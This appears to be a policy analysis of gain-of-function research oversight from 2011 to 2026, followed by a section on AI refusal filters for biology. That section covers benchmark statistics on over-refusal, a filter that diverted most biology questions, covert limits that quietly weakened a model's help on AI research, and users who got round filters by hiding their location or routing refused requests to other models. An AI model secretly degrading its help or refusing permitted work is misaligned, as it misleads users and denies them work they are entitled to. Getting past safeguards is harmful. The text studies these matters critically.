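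In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions of papers on H5N1 but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The board had never before advised against publishing a paper in full. It judged that a pandemic from such a virus could do harm on an unusual scale, and that this outweighed the benefits of publishing everything. Governments would still learn from the conclusions that H5N1 might become a pandemic virus. The US government would set up a system to give the full text to health officials and researchers who needed it.

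Nobody managed to set up that system. Alberts, who by then edited *Science*, said the journal's response would depend on a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. Officials had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the text on. Export law was another obstacle. The usual exemption for basic research covers openly published results, so a paper circulated privately might need a licence. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the final version to *Science*. It was also late to keep the results secret, since Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September.

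In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, mostly flu researchers and health officials. They favored publishing both papers in full after a delay over publishing edited versions at once. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new data and to hear a classified briefing. It voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

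The board had learned that the viruses were less dangerous than many people had assumed. Kawaoka's virus had killed no ferrets, and Fouchier clarified in his revised paper that ferrets infected through the air had not died either. The board also concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help people watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

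The new evidence was a good reason for the board to change its advice, but its options had also narrowed. In December it had expected there to be a way to share the details with only some people. By March it had to choose between sharing them with everyone or almost no one. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that selective access was wrong in principle.

### The ethics of withholding a result

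Supporters of the cuts argued that a pandemic would kill people in every country, and that none of those people had agreed to bear that risk so that a few scientists could publish. They also pointed out that publication is irreversible.

Opponents replied that secrecy also put the public at risk. People who test poultry for flu needed to know which changes in the virus to look for, and many of them worked in poorer countries that could not count on early access to the results. Some of those countries had supplied the virus samples on which flu research depends. In a 2011 agreement, World Health Organization members had promised that countries sharing samples would share in the benefits. Withholding the results would have looked like a breach of that promise and might have made those countries less willing to send samples again. Kawaoka added that enough was already public for someone to attempt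 similar work, so the cuts to the papers would mainly hinder legitimate researchers.

The research seems to have brought some of the promised benefit. In 2014 scientists involved in choosing flu strains for vaccines reported that such findings had helped them recognise worrying viruses in Cambodia. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others doubted that anyone could reliably predict a virus's behaviour from changes of this kind. No one is known to have used either paper in an attack, though this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

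Lipsitch and Alison Galvani thought the debate about publication had come too late. In 2014 they applied a principle from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, which accepts a risk to people only if the result matters to humanity and cannot be obtained more safely. They believed that less dangerous research could do as much to improve vaccines. They also calculated that if ten laboratories ran the riskier experiments for ten years, there was a nearly 20% chance that at least one worker would be infected. Most such infections would not start a pandemic, but editing a paper cannot prevent them because they happen during the research.

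### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Flu researchers had by then tried stopping voluntarily. In January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the halt lasted until January 2013 and was meant to give the community time to discuss the risks. Most participants would have been free to restart whenever they liked.

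Accidents in federal laboratories led to a stricter halt. In the summer of 2014 the CDC discovered that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances that laboratories were safe less convincing.

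The White House announced the pause on 17 October. It halted new federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials also asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop. Tests of viruses collected from nature could still be funded unless the tests were likely to have those effects.

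Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said that the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that the agency later let ten of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS. For an exception, the head of the funding agency had to find the work urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The case for an exception was strongest for MERS, a coronavirus that spread from camels to people and killed about a third of the patients known to have it. Ordinary mice do not become ill from it, and researchers needed a suitable animal in which to test drugs and vaccines. NIH reinstated nearly half the projects, which suggests that the pause was too broad at first, but the exceptions also limited the damage.

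Nobody has measured the benefits or harms of the pause. If the other 11 projects stopped for all 38 months, researchers lost about 35 project-years. If each project-year was as risky as one laboratory operating for a year, the estimate by Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby described earlier implies that the pause removed between a 0.35% and a 3.5% chance of an accidental pandemic. Fouchier's estimate implies that it removed about one chance in a billion. Even a 0.35% chance would justify a pause that did far more harm, while one chance in a billion would hardly justify a pause at all. The range of 0.35% to 3.5% is probably too high, because not all the stopped projects involved viruses likely to spread between people.

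The government used the pause to commission a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages and the ethical analysis by Selgelid that contains the flu example discussed earlier. The assessment compared the risks of different experiments, but there was too little data on accidents to estimate how high any of those risks was. After more than three years of study, people were worried about a narrower range of work but had not settled the central disagreement.

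The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a permanent review for work likely to create or use a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. A departmental committee had to check, among other things, that no safer method would work as well and that the benefits justified the risks. It reviewed only a few projects. In 2019, *Science* reported that the committee had approved two flu projects, which the department had not announced.

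Critics of the system said it depended too much on the funders. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how NIH scientists decided in 2016 whether the pause covered a proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the group, committee members privately discussed whether the proposal needed closer scrutiny but relied on assumptions and allowed it to proceed. In 2023, Congress's auditors also found that the health department had not made clear what it meant by work "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen.

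### The policy that lasted no time at all

In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace the separate American policies on dual-use research and on potential pandemic pathogens. It still separated dual-use research of concern, which covered a wider range of pathogens than before, from work that might make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic, which needed more demanding review. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces a *Science* report, notes that more studies would need special review but that the rules were narrower than those proposed the year before.

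People on both sides of the argument liked it. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*. He said it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but complained that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, who worries more about obstructing useful research, was also fairly positive, though she said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

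Universities had prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

### From review to prohibition

The White House's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and said "dangerous gain-of-function research" could cause widespread deaths. It suspended federal funding for such work until a new policy was ready. The policy was not ready until July 2026, more than ten months past the deadline.

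The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of achieving one:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms;
- disrupting a helpful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
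- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to something like public health, farming, the economy or national security. Under the definition, an information hazard can count as such a harm.

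The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. But the 2012 policy required a review and covered only listed agents, while the new one forbids the work and covers any harmful microorganism or biological toxin. Removing the list deals with the complaint that the older policy missed dangerous work on other organisms. It also requires every scientist who studies an infection to judge whether an experiment falls under the rule.

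Nobody has made mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Some scientists fear that natural defences would not recognise them and that they could threaten life everywhere, while others think a ban is premature. This part of the policy comes closest to meeting Gardiner's conditions for maximin, because the probability is unknown, the worst case is unacceptable, and a ban stops little existing work. However, it is still disputed whether that worst case is realistic.

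Another part of the policy denies federal money to all life sciences research in "countries of concern", including China, however safe the experiment is. For work in other countries, the funding agency must check that the institution meets American safety standards.

### Prohibited and "potential"

The rules for a project depend largely on how likely one of the seven outcomes is.

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Category, if serious harm to society could follow | Federal funding |
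|---|---|---|
| The project seeks it, achieves it or runs a "substantial risk" of it | Dangerous gain-of-function | Banned |
| Relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Possible after outside review |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Ordinary rules |

The policy gives no figures for these terms, so two careful scientists could put the same experiment in different rows. In Manson's terms, the policy has a clear remedy and a list of damages but a vague standard of evidence.

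How far benefits count is also unclear. The opening passage says that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", which rules out weighing benefits. But a footnote to the definition says that officials should weigh the harm against a project's contribution to drugs, vaccines and other countermeasures. The first passage might therefore forbid a vaccine study with a substantial risk of producing a resistant virus, while the footnote might permit it.

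Before applying for money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether a project falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution make an initial assessment of its risks and benefits. If the agency considers funding the project, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research.

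The material next goes to one government-wide review body, made up of officials and outside experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. Its main task is to ensure that the project stays out of the prohibited category. It should make a recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days of receiving the material "to the extent practicable". The 90 days exclude the time needed to prepare the assessments, and a late review has no automatic consequence. Expedited reviews for emergencies and national security should take no more than 30 days.

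The policy requires the body to publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 version. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless.

### Penalties, papers and computers

Researchers or institutions that commit a violation can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Officials may treat one employee's violation as the employer's. Contracts and grants must also make compliance a condition that matters to payment, so recipients who make false statements about it can be sued for three times the government's loss.

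Scientists who discover during a project that it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. They can also be penalised for failing to recognise the problem. These rules encourage scientists to report too much or avoid the field. Suppose a review takes six months and a violation would mean losing five years of funding. A scientist who wanted only to minimise lost time should ask for a review whenever the chance that officials would later find a violation exceeds 10%, and might reasonably drop the idea instead.

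The policy places much lighter limits on papers. Authors must describe their safety measures and review status if a journal asks, and journals "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly, but neither provision requires anyone to cut a result. However, researchers must agree to a plan as a condition of funding, and it can include warning a journal before they submit a paper and managing what they share. If an agency used such a condition to withhold unclassified findings, it would again raise the question of whether officials may do so without the statute that NSDD-189 requires.

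Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. A scientist may develop software that designs new pathogens and use it to produce designs, but a proposal to make one of the organisms falls under the policy. The exemption is consistent with the fear of accidents, since a computer file cannot infect anyone. It does less to address the policy's concern with information hazards, because a design might help someone else make the pathogen. The government has left that problem to DNA screening and to a group of officials who will monitor developments in biology and AI, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

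The policy only partly covers privately funded work. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must look for risky privately funded projects and report them every year. One that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

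### The suspended tuberculosis studies

The wait for the policy stopped research projects. In 2025 NIH asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify work that might fall under the executive order. The staff drew up a list, then removed projects they judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH said the staff had made that judgement "inappropriately" and that its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

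More than 40 projects were suspended as a result. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies after NIH reviewers considered them safe. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 under the outcome about drug resistance.

Drug resistance is a reasonable concern in tuberculosis, since antibiotics are the main reason the disease is manageable. But resistant strains already circulate in nature, and most of the suspended studies were examining how the bacterium resists drugs, persists despite treatment or evades the immune system. Some were designed to weaken the bacterium, according to Treatment Action Group. Tuberculosis also spreads slowly, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic.

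It does kill about 1.3 million people a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the suspended projects together had a 1% chance of leading to an advance that would cut those deaths by 1%. Each year of delay would then cause 130 expected deaths. If the feared outbreak would kill 100,000 people, the suspension would have to lower the yearly chance of that outbreak by more than 1.3 in 1,000 to be worthwhile. Neither NIH nor the White House has published an estimate that would show whether it does.

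Some of the other cases are harder to defend. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, describes suspended projects that studied the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses, without using any pathogen directly. At the time of the report, 40 projects from 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, and NIH had since stopped at least several more.

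### Whether the new rules are clear enough

*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, by NIH's director (Bhattacharya, 2026), presents the policy as the first explicit government-wide ban on research that could endanger American lives. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Bhattacharya argued that some research is too risky to pursue and that funders should no longer assess their own projects. The second argument is persuasive because an agency that has chosen a project has a reason to think well of it. The handling of the Wuhan proposal, if the campaigners' account is right, also shows how informal such an agency's checks could be.

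The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) also claims, in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said that its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This suggests that the standard is not clear. His criticism is more telling than it would be from a scientist who opposed regulation, because he found the 2024 version clearer than its predecessors.

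Gronvall went further and said she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on" all kinds of infectious disease research. That motive is difficult to prove, and the policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Her practical objection is stronger. Researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results, yet they can face penalties under the policy for failing to foresee or recognise a dangerous result.

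In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, similarly warned that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards but would rather spend money on safer facilities and training at home than prohibit useful research.

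Agencies could fix much of the vagueness by publishing examples of banned and permitted experiments, and by letting scientists ask for a ruling without risking a penalty for having misjudged their own work. Neither change would require allowing an experiment that the government wants to stop. Without them, the ban could easily deter scientists from permitted research as well.

### What had changed by December 2026

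Counting from its date of issue, 20 July, the policy sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The government-wide review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Funding agencies' guidance for research institutions, and lists of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions' own review committees, and new terms in grants and contracts |

The text's opening section gives agencies 180 days to publish the guidance, but a later section gives them 120. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter deadline and states that projects already flagged will remain paused until the guidance and the review body are in place.

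NIH appears to have missed its own 120-day deadline. In late November, a week after it passed, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and told researchers to keep watching for guidance. The same list included NIH's instructions on DNA screening, which NIH had issued on 13 November, eight days after the White House announced the screening policy. It is not clear whether the review body has started work.

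If the guidance arrives on schedule by mid-January 2027 and the review body takes its full 90 days, the first decisions on the projects NIH suspended in July 2025 will come in April 2027, 21 months after the work stopped.

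## Setting refusals and vetted access in AI systems

The projects that NIH suspended are on hold until they are reviewed, but a company that runs an AI system has seconds to decide whether to answer a biologist's question. It usually doesn't know who is asking or why, and it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices a pattern. The new American policy exempts most purely computational work, so the company largely sets its own rules.

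### Five ways to withhold an answer

Developers train models to decline certain requests. A model reads the whole request before it answers, so in principle it can tell someone making an antivenom from someone making a venom. In practice, training also makes it cautious about harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) cites an earlier test of 32 models, in which those that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones.

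Large providers also run a separate filter, or classifier, usually a smaller AI system that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. It works quickly but tends to react to vocabulary, so it may block a request about antivenom because it contains the word "toxin". It can also react to text the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations.

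A provider can reroute a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which gives an attacker less help and still gives everyone else some. Honest users lose more when their tasks are harder. A student with a question about enzymes may not notice the switch, but a chemist whose problem only the best model can solve may get nothing useful.

Developers can also leave dangerous texts out of the training data. Marshall and colleagues suggest this for a narrow set of topics, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. The method still works after someone copies the model's file, so it is one of the few that suit openly released models. But the omission applies to every user. If the omitted papers also explain how to defend against a pathogen, even a vaccine researcher who proves their identity cannot get that knowledge from the model. Omitting texts is also less effective when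 the model can search the web.

A provider can also offer vetted access. The people it wrongly turns away tend to be those who are hard to check, such as students, independent researchers, staff of new companies, and scientists in countries where the provider cannot confirm what an institution does.

### Why most of the people a filter stops are honest

Imagine that a provider receives 10 million biology requests in a year, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others:

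95% × 100 = 95 malicious requests stopped

1% × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000 harmless requests stopped

Although the filter sounds accurate, it refuses over 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it catches. Making it more sensitive would hardly change this, because even if it caught all 100 malicious requests, it would still refuse 1,000 harmless ones for each. To refuse no more harmless requests than malicious ones, it would have to wrongly refuse only about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests.

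Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem in longer tasks. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that when an AI agent works through many steps by itself, a refusal at any step can ruin the whole task. If each step of a harmless 20-step task had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, about 18% of such tasks would be refused at least once.

An accurate second check would greatly reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose the provider sent only the flagged requests to a slower, more careful system that cleared 95% of the harmless ones and blocked 90% of the malicious ones. About 5,000 harmless requests and 85 malicious ones would remain blocked, or about 58 harmless requests for each malicious one.

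Defenders of strict filters can accept this arithmetic and still reply that most refusals do very little harm. If each one wastes ten minutes, 100,000 of them waste about 17,000 hours, or roughly a fifth of a 40-year working life. Even if a lost working life counts as a death, a filter that wasted this much time would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by more than about 1 in 50 million.

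That defence assumes that each refusal wastes only ten minutes. If the 100,000 refusals also delayed by three months a vaccine that would save 400 lives a year, they would cause 100 deaths. To be justified, the filter would then have to lower the risk by more than 1 in 100,000, about 500 times the earlier threshold. So the ratio of honest requests refused to malicious ones caught doesn't show whether a filter is worth having. A provider needs to know how many refusals only annoy people and how many stop useful work. The provider also can't count each catch as a prevented catastrophe, since most people who ask a malicious question would fail later anyway.

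### Two tests of what models refuse

Two groups published tests in July 2026 that measured both kinds of mistake in biology. Their results look inconsistent.

| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or sensitive requests | 398 direct questions | 46 fictional projects, each with a concealed hazard |
| Harmless or routine requests | 144 questions | 61 tasks adapted from published research |
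| What the researchers tested | 52 models without tools | 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | 5.6% to 96.4% | 1% to 62% |
| Refusal of harmless or routine requests | About 0% to 24% | 7% to 74% |

Fifteen experts wrote the questions for BioTIER, and Marshall and colleagues put each one to each model ten times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the dangerous questions, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. Most models refused less than 2% of the harmless questions, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which refused 73% of the dangerous ones.

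Other results suggest that some of the usefulness lost for safety was lost unnecessarily. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of the dangerous questions, almost as many as Sonnet 4.6, and was among several Claude models that wrongly refused only 11% to 14% of the harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up 28 percentage points from a run a few weeks earlier, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. By the later run, nearly all of its refusals came from a separate filter. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5 became 15 points more permissive and xAI's Grok 4.20 became 12 points more permissive, so the date of such figures matters.

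BioSecBench-Refusal reports much worse results for filters. Fourteen experts wrote its tasks, most of which came with data files for the AI agent to analyse. One routine task is to design small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One dangerous task is to help produce a protein that turns out, on analysis, to be a toxin. Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91.

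Wintermute and colleagues conclude that most refusals were reactions to wording. The provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, for example, while the model itself declined only 4%. A separate filter has little besides the wording to assess, because it acts before the model has analysed anything.

The two tests' results are more consistent than they seem. Most of BioTIER's dangerous questions ask for dangerous things openly, so a filter that relies on wording will often catch them. BioSecBench-Refusal deliberately separates wording from hazard, using routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and dangerous tasks without it. Together the results suggest that present filters are fairly good at stopping a novice who asks openly but poor at recognising a hazard that takes expertise to see. The 74% figure is also unsuitable for the base-rate calculation, because ordinary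 biology questions contain far fewer alarming words than BioSecBench-Refusal's tasks do.

The groups also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Of BioTIER's 398 sensitive questions, 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues would let models answer these questions for verified scientists but not for the public, so refusing an unverified user counts as a success. BioSecBench-Refusal counts the refusal of similar work from the published literature as a hindrance to research. However, Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that each developer must decide how strict to be.

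Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will judge requests better if they can reason about the biology. To test this, they asked the models to decide whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5 also declined 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgement, up from 4%. Asking it to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to refuse any task, but only slightly better at identifying real hazards. The sample is small because the filters blocked many tasks before the models could judge them, and newer models may do better. Still, these models were far from good enough to serve as the careful second check in the earlier calculation.

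Both groups withhold most of their questions. Marshall and colleagues also decline to name one dangerous topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question, because naming it would create an attention hazard. These omissions prevent outside biologists from checking whether they would have called the same requests dangerous.

### How Fable 5 treated biologists

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that company tests showed it could significantly help a malicious user. Anthropic expected many false positives but accepted them because making the filter more precise first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or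 months.

The decision gave programmers and office workers the model at once, but its drawbacks fell mostly on biologists, doctors and patients. That may have been better than making everyone wait, since people with biology questions could still use the older models. But it also meant Anthropic tuned its filter on live users, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

Individual complaints can show that a filter blocks a certain kind of question, but not how often. Cremieux wrote in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that safeguards like those at launch would keep people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and that a past interest in biology might get every question refused. Anthropic's later account supports the complaint about health and coursework. The claim about past interest is more speculative, but it is possible in principle because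 the filter reads the model's memory of earlier conversations.

In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it, and reported that the number of biology requests going to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%. If users asked similar questions before and after, Anthropic was willing two months later to answer at least 85% of the requests that the original filter had diverted. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter still generally responded to harmful and dual-use content, but it published no figure for the dangerous requests that the filter missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change made the filter less safe.

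The update mostly helped people with medical and educational questions. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist whose ordinary question is diverted would probably call it a false positive, but Anthropic would not, because it meant the filter to cover dual-use work. A company can therefore report a low rate of false positives while its filter keeps most of a profession from using the model for their work.

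Anthropic charges for requests in some categories, including biology, even when its filters block them before the model has answered. It does this to disrupt organised attacks on the filters, and says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates. But when malicious requests are as rare as in the calculation above, most of the people charged for blocked requests will be honest, even if the filter has a very low false-positive rate.

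Anthropic's own protein-design work gives some evidence of what biologists were missing. In August, the company published results obtained partly with its Mythos models, and its *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that its most capable model was blocking life science research tasks for other people. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that nearly half of the proteins Claude Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets did so in laboratory tests. The usual success rate is 10% to 15%. A team that needed ten working designs would have to test about 20 at the higher rate and 65 to 100 at the usual one. However, scientists whose requests Fable sends to Opus 5 lose only the difference between the two Claude models, which is probably smaller than this gap, and designing a molecule is only an early stage in making a drug.

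Anthropic kept the restriction on professional biology in Fable 5.1 but loosened the one on software security. It says the new model's security filter interrupts programming sessions about 60% less often than Fable 5's did. The model will look for flaws in code but not build tools to exploit them. Defensive work is easier to separate from offensive work in software than in biology, where making a vaccine can require growing the pathogen.

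### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also had restrictions on AI research. Anthropic described them in the model's 319-page system card, the technical report released with it, but users would not be told when the restrictions affected their work. Willison (2026), a software developer, drew attention to the passage the next day and quoted Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that recent models could speed up their own development, so it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service.

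Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic promptly apologised in a statement to *Wired*, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promising to make the limits visible (quoted in Willison, 2026, on 11 June). It now tells users when it reroutes a request involving one of the restricted tasks, which it describes as a narrow set that includes training infrastructure and AI chip design. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

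One argument for hiding a limit is that every visible refusal gives an attacker a clue about where the boundary lies. The same argument applies to hiding which DNA suppliers fail to screen. But secretly weakened help does damage that an open refusal doesn't. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the assistant's help had been weakened, and may abandon a good idea or publish a false result. Users can't appeal against a restriction they haven't noticed, and nobody outside the company can measure the harm it does. Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from slowing its rivals, so outsiders had a particular reason to want to see what it restricted.

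### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that might support biological weapons. The company named no institutions or countries and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

- In May the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have used gain-of-function methods on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes long-lasting pain. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute.
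- A researcher planned experiments on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, which Anthropic thinks provided mainly clerical help.
- Someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus.
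- A researcher built a catalogue of venom proteins and software to optimise them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other drugs, but some of the proteins cause paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but its filter had allowed most of the work in the last three cases. This was deliberate in the venom and toxin cases, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, not to screen experts designing new molecules. The company concludes that no filter can screen such experts on its own, since someone developing a drug and someone developing a poison can make the same request.

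The evidence of bad intent is weak. In all five cases, people evaded Anthropic's controls, especially its limits on where people may use Claude. But a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use the product, whatever the research is for. Vague progress reports could be a sign of a weapons programme or of a scientist protecting unpublished work. The military institute is more worrying, although armies also study tropical diseases to protect their troops.

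Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than the published evidence when he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI.

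Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This finding is more useful than the five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were striking. It suggests that a user's worrying affiliation is a poor guide to what they are working on.

Anthropic withheld the names and scientific details, so independent experts mostly cannot check its judgement. It had decent reasons, since publishing them could have endangered the scientists or spread hazardous ideas. The cases are good evidence that state-supported scientists want American AI models for sensitive work and will break the provider's rules to get them, but weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon or that refusing to help made a weapon less likely.

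### When another model will answer

After the filter stopped the chikungunya application, Anthropic found that it had come through a service used by dozens of life scientists. The service's developers had set it up to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the research continued.

BioTIER shows how widely such substitutes are available. The open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download and run, all ranked in the lower half for refusing dangerous questions. The highest refusal rate among them was 47%, and the model that refused least answered 379 of the 398 questions at least in part. Marshall and colleagues warn that these differences let people look for a model that will answer, and want developers to adopt a shared minimum standard.

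If nine in ten of the malicious users a filter stopped could get equally good help elsewhere, the filter in the earlier calculation would deny help to only nine or ten of the 95 it caught. The provider would then be refusing more than 10,000 honest requests for each malicious user it hindered. But honest users can switch too, so each wrongful refusal does less harm. A filter on a model no better than the free alternatives therefore does little good and little harm, apart from wasting people's time.

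The case for strict refusals is strongest while a model is clearly ahead of other models. BioTIER counts an answer if it contains the substance the user asked for, without testing whether it is correct or would help someone in a laboratory. An old open model that answers nearly everything may still give poor advice, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that refusals by the best models are pointless. In the bird flu case, the researcher could still use Claude, but the filters limited them to models that could not do expert work.

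That advantage may last less than a year if Schneier is right about how quickly open models catch up. Anthropic adds that companies can train a rival model on Claude's answers, which can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards, even when the answers have little to do with biology or hacking. As open models improve, a provider's filter prevents less harm, and the provider should narrow it accordingly, unless developers or governments can restrict the open models too.

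Refusals may also cause providers to lose sight of suspicious users, a drawback the arithmetic leaves out. Anthropic learned of the five cases because the scientists were using its service, but someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. This is a reason to investigate some users before banning them, but not to help them with a dangerous experiment in the meantime.

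### Who counts as a trusted scientist

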